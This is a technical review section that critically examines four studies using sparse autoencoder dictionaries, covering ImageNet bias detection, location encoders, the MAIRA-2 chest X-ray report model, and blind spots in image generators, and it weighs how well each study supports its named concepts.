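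## Four applications and the evidence behind their concepts

Researchers already use dictionaries to draw practical conclusions about photographs, places on Earth, X-ray reports and image generators. Two of the four studies below use a dictionary to measure images, while the other two try to find out what a model has learned, which requires different evidence.

### Bias in image datasets

About 75% of the ImageNet photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, and only 15% are underwater, so a classifier may learn to recognise the beach instead of the turtle. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) search for such imbalances without listing them in advance. They trained an L1 SAE with 32,768 components on CLIP's patch embeddings of ImageNet and averaged each component's codes over the patches in each photograph. They dropped components that were never strongly active or were active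 almost everywhere, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named each one from its top five images, but the search for bias doesn't use the names.

For each class, the method takes the 20 components with the highest average codes and separates *target* concepts, which define the class, from *context* concepts, which merely accompany it. It does this by editing photographs. One version hides the area where the component is active, and another shows only that area. CLIP then measures how similar each version is to the class name. With s for this similarity, the alignment score is the average over photographs of

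½ · [s(whole) / s(area hidden) + s(area only) / s(whole)]

For the class "freight car", hiding the area of the "freight train" component lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only that area raised it to 0.27. The score is ½ · (1.25 + 1.08) = 1.17, which makes "freight train" a target concept. Hiding railway tracks or graffiti barely changed the similarity, so these are context concepts.

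The method uses CLIP both to find the components and to judge which ones are target concepts. If CLIP itself relied on beaches to recognise sea turtles, the method could accept "beach" as a target concept and miss the bias it was meant to detect. To test this, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's similarity scores for "albatross" were higher with the ocean backgrounds (0.281 against 0.252), but the ocean component's alignment scores were only 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for the seabird component. CLIP models trained on three different datasets also produced largely the same target concepts. These results are reassuring, but the albatross test covers only one class, and all three models learned from captioned web images.

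A context concept counts as a *bias* for a class if its average code in that class is at least one standard deviation above the average for the class's context concepts. This rule compares a concept with others in the same class, not with its own strength in other classes. If grass were equally common in every class, it could count as a bias in all of them, even though it would not help a classifier tell the classes apart.

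Choi and Lim used six labelled datasets to compare components with annotations. For each label, they used training images to choose the best component and cut-off, then calculated F1 on test images. As a baseline, they used a language model to predict whether the label applied, based on a caption generated by LLaVA-NeXT.

| Labels | Best component, F1 | Captions, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 |
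| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The average varied by only 0.01 across four seeds. The labels are independent and the test images are new, so the result is good evidence that single components track many visual properties. The comparison with captions is less fair, because the components were matched using labels, while LLaVA-NeXT wrote general descriptions without being told which property mattered. Asking it about each property directly would have been a stronger baseline. A linear probe would also have shown how much information the components miss.

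The six datasets together have a little over 200 labels, so most of the 3,103 components remain unchecked. The evidence for the components' names is weaker. GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT named the components from the same top images, and the two sets of names had an average similarity of 0.862, measured with an OpenAI text model. But "knitted fringe" and "textured" scored 0.81 on the same measure, so 0.862 doesn't show close agreement. Nobody tested the names on held-out images.

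The method also found known biases in three datasets. Choi and Lim took the ten test images with the highest codes for each bias concept and counted how many showed the expected property. On two datasets all of them did, but two earlier methods also scored 100%. On NICO++, where each of six classes has its own typical background, 73–74% did, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method and about 17% for guessing.

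The newly discovered biases include necklaces on mannequins and a link between ice rinks and New York City. There are no labels to confirm these biases. The name of the second may be too specific, and photographs of rinks among skyscrapers in other cities would test this.

### Embeddings of places

A location encoder is a network that turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, trained dictionaries for three of them. SatCLIP learned to match places with satellite images, GeoCLIP learned to match them with Flickr photographs, and Climplicit learned from climate data. Each dictionary was a BatchTopK SAE with as many components as the embedding had dimensions (256 to 1,024) and about 20 active codes. For places spread evenly over land, explained variance was 0.52 for GeoCLIP and above 0.9 for the other two.

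The input to these models is two numbers, so there are no top images in the usual sense. Betti and colleagues instead looked at satellite images and photographs from the places where a component was most active, and plotted those places on a map. They also calculated two versions of the Monosemanticity Score, one measuring whether the places look alike and the other whether they are close together.

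Among Climplicit's highest-scoring components, one was active in the Amazon rainforest and another in Australian deserts. Others combined different landscapes within a region, such as farmland and desert around the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. The photographs for one Middle Eastern component showed archaeological sites, and those for another included a wedding canopy and a dance.

These images are more independent evidence for some encoders than for others. SatCLIP's own image encoder measured the similarity of the satellite images, and GeoCLIP's measured that of the photographs. A high score for SatCLIP on satellite images is therefore partly circular, because its location embeddings were trained to match that image encoder's output.

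For Climplicit, the images are outside evidence, but they can suggest the wrong name. Climate data contain nothing about archaeology or weddings, so a component with either name presumably represents a region or its climate, and the photographs show what visitors like to photograph there. "Rainforest" and "desert" are more believable names because both depend on climate.

A component's geographic pattern is weaker evidence of a real concept than it looks, because the model takes coordinates as input. If an encoder gives nearby places similar embeddings, its components will tend to cover connected regions. Nearby places also look alike, so a component that only marks an area could score well on both geographic closeness and visual similarity. Comparing its scores with those of randomly placed regions of the same size would show how much proximity alone contributes. Checking distant places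 would also help, since a rainforest component should be active in the Congo basin as well as the Amazon.

Two coordinates determine each embedding, so the embeddings of all places form a surface. As with hue, a dictionary can cover this surface with many small regions whose borders are partly arbitrary. This may explain why some components mix farmland with desert. Betti and colleagues trained with three seeds but did not report whether the same regions appeared each time.

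Some high-scoring components were active around Greenland, where the satellite images contained visible faults. These components are useful for cleaning the data. But an encoder could represent the faults themselves only if it had learned from such images. Climplicit had not, so its components could at most represent the area where the faults occur.

Betti and colleagues also used the SpLiCE method to decompose the embeddings into words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 200 geographic words, GeoCLIP's embeddings of the Sahara gave "desert" and "wadi", a dry riverbed, while SatCLIP's gave "orchard" and "butte". "Orchard" describes the Sahara poorly, but the fault may lie in the separate text encoder that the researchers had to train to connect SatCLIP's embeddings to words.

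The most useful missing check would be to compare the components with maps of land cover and climate zones. These maps could provide labels for places worldwide, and one could then calculate an F1 score for every component, as Choi and Lim did for photographs. Removing a component and measuring the effect on a practical task, such as predicting temperature, would test whether its information matters.

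### A model that writes X-ray reports

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) decomposed embeddings from the middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model. Their Matryoshka SAE had 16,384 components and 256 active codes on average.

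MAIRA-2 uses 1,369 embeddings for each X-ray. The researchers kept only the last one, to avoid interpreting an incomplete image, and kept most of the text embeddings. In one example with three X-rays, 176 of 4,348 embeddings remained, and at most three of those came from images. The dictionary therefore mainly describes what the model represents while it processes text. The researchers also accidentally reversed the order of the Matryoshka blocks, putting the largest first, and they think this slightly lowered the naming scores.

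GPT-4o named each component from 50 text passages, then used the name to predict whether the component was active in up to 200 passages from other patients. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.75 for only 288 components (1.8%) and below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as the level of guessing, for 7,500 (46%).

But on a balanced test, a judge who always answers "active" would get an F1 of 0.67. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the judge answered "active" too often, which suggests that the names were too general. A component with an F1 of 0.6 may therefore have a useless name, and the share of badly named components is probably well above 46%. Even the 288 best names may not fit weaker activations, since the active test passages came from the top fifth of codes.

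The well-named components covered surgical clips, scoliosis, pacemakers and the word "however". Some components were duplicates, such as two for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Many low-scoring components got the same vague names, and 17 shared one about comparing current and earlier images.

Bouzid and colleagues withheld the X-rays from GPT-4o because two studies from 2024 had questioned how reliably general GPT-4 models read chest X-rays. A misread X-ray could put the wrong finding into a component's name and also distort the test of that name. A current model might do better. The researchers also tried giving GPT-4o the report's findings as a description of the image, but this did not increase the number of well-named components.

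A component named after pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, has passed a test on text only. It might respond to the words "pleural effusion" without detecting fluid in an X-ray. To test this, radiologists could label the X-rays, and researchers could compare those labels with the component's code at the image position, before the text mentions any finding.

For steering, Bouzid and colleagues selected 67 components as a best case, most of which had very good names. They added a component's atom, multiplied by ten, at every position while MAIRA-2 wrote reports for 7,906 X-ray studies. GPT-4o then judged whether each report had changed in the way the component's name suggested (on target) or in other ways (off target).

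| Component or group | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Clear lungs | Only on-target changes in 11.3% of reports, the best result |
| Pleural effusion | Both kinds of change in 27.4% |
| Scoliosis, rib fractures, notification by telephone | Off-target changes in over half, almost none on target |
| All 67 components | No change in about 35% |

Some of these changes would be dangerous in a hospital. In one report, steering towards clear lungs replaced the mention of a new shadow that might have been pneumonia with a statement that the lungs were clear. The judge counted this as a perfect success. In another report, the telephone component added findings of air around the right lung and fluid around the left.

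The edit may have been too large. The average embedding had a length of about 22, so if the atoms have length 1, as they usually do, the added vector was nearly half as long as the average embedding. An edit of that size could disrupt a report whatever its direction, and the study did not test random directions of the same length. That test is also needed to interpret the successful edits. If unrelated edits often add an effusion, as the telephone component did, then getting an effusion from the effusion component is weaker evidence that it represents effusion. The study also did not ablate components, so we don't know whether MAIRA-2 relies on them for ordinary reports.

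### What image generators leave out

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that image generators draw too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection, and had four generators draw a new image for each caption: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They decomposed the DINOv2 patch embeddings of all the images with an archetypal SAE, whose atoms stay close to real embeddings. It had 32,000 components and five active codes per patch. The score for each component is

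δ = σ(average code in generated images − average code in real images)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A score of 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

A score can be low even if a generator draws the object. The dictionary was trained only on ImageNet photographs, so a generated bird feeder with a slightly unnatural texture might not activate the right component, although a person would recognise it. With only five codes per patch, a component for that texture could also displace the bird feeder component. Captions may also lower the score. If a garden photograph contains a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention, the generator isn't prompted to draw one.

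Chance may also affect the scores. By the formula above, a score below 0.1 requires the average codes to differ by more than 2.2. Bohacek and colleagues report that few codes reach 10, so a suppressed concept would have to appear in roughly a fifth or more of the real images to score that low. Bird feeders surely don't appear that often. The published scores therefore seem to include further rescaling, and the paper mentions a normalisation step without defining it.

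This step makes rare and common concepts comparable, but it also magnifies random differences. A concept that appears in five real images and one generated image would look strongly suppressed. But if each of the six images were equally likely to come from either set, at least five would be real 11% of the time. With thousands of rare concepts, that would produce hundreds of false blind spots. The study found that rare concepts differed most and attributed this to the generators, but noise would produce the same pattern. Comparing two random halves of the real images would show how large the noise is.

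The differences between generators are evidence that the dictionary alone did not cause the low and high scores. If it had, all four generators should have had nearly the same scores. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated at 0.82, but those of version 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. These lower correlations are only weak evidence that the generators share blind spots, because every generator was compared with the same real images. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 if all the averages varied independently and by the same amount.

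The best evidence comes from a follow-up test of two concepts. ChatGPT-4o wrote 50 prompts asking for each object, and the researchers generated five images per prompt. The dictionary ranked the images, and people then reviewed all of them. Kandinsky generally failed to draw bird feeders, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw them. The reverse was true for shiny DVD discs. Because the prompts named the object and people judged the results, missing captions or a fault in the dictionary can't easily explain these differences. But the test covers only two chosen concepts, and the paper gives no success rates.

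For the remaining concepts, one could pass real photographs through the part of a generator that compresses and redraws images. This keeps most of the content but adds the texture of a generated image. If the bird feeder code fell, the dictionary would be reacting to texture. Another check would be to train a second dictionary on both real and generated images.

### Which claims the studies support

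Calling a concept real can mean that the embeddings contain a recurring structure, that the concept's name is accurate, or that the model uses the concept. The four studies support these claims to different degrees.

| Study | Structure in the embeddings | Accurate name | Use by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and Lim | Good: label scores barely change across four seeds | Good for components matched to labels, unknown for most others | Not tested, since they edited photographs instead of embeddings |
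| Betti and colleagues | Weak: regions may have arbitrary borders | Plausible for rainforest and desert, doubtful for archaeology | Not tested |
| Bouzid and colleagues | Moderate for 288 components, from one dictionary | Moderate for strong codes in text, untested on X-rays | Some signs from steering, without random controls |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Little direct evidence, from one dictionary | Good for two concepts, mostly untested for others | Not tested |

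The empty results in the last column matter less for the first and last studies because they use CLIP and DINOv2 as measuring instruments. A component that reliably detects beaches is good enough for finding beach photographs, whether or not CLIP relies on it. The generator study specifically requires its components to detect the same things in generated images as in real ones.

For MAIRA-2, the central question is whether the model uses the concepts, because Bouzid and colleagues hoped that steering could make it leave out findings on which it is unreliable. This would require changing one finding without affecting the rest of the report, and even the best of the 67 components did so in only about one report in nine.
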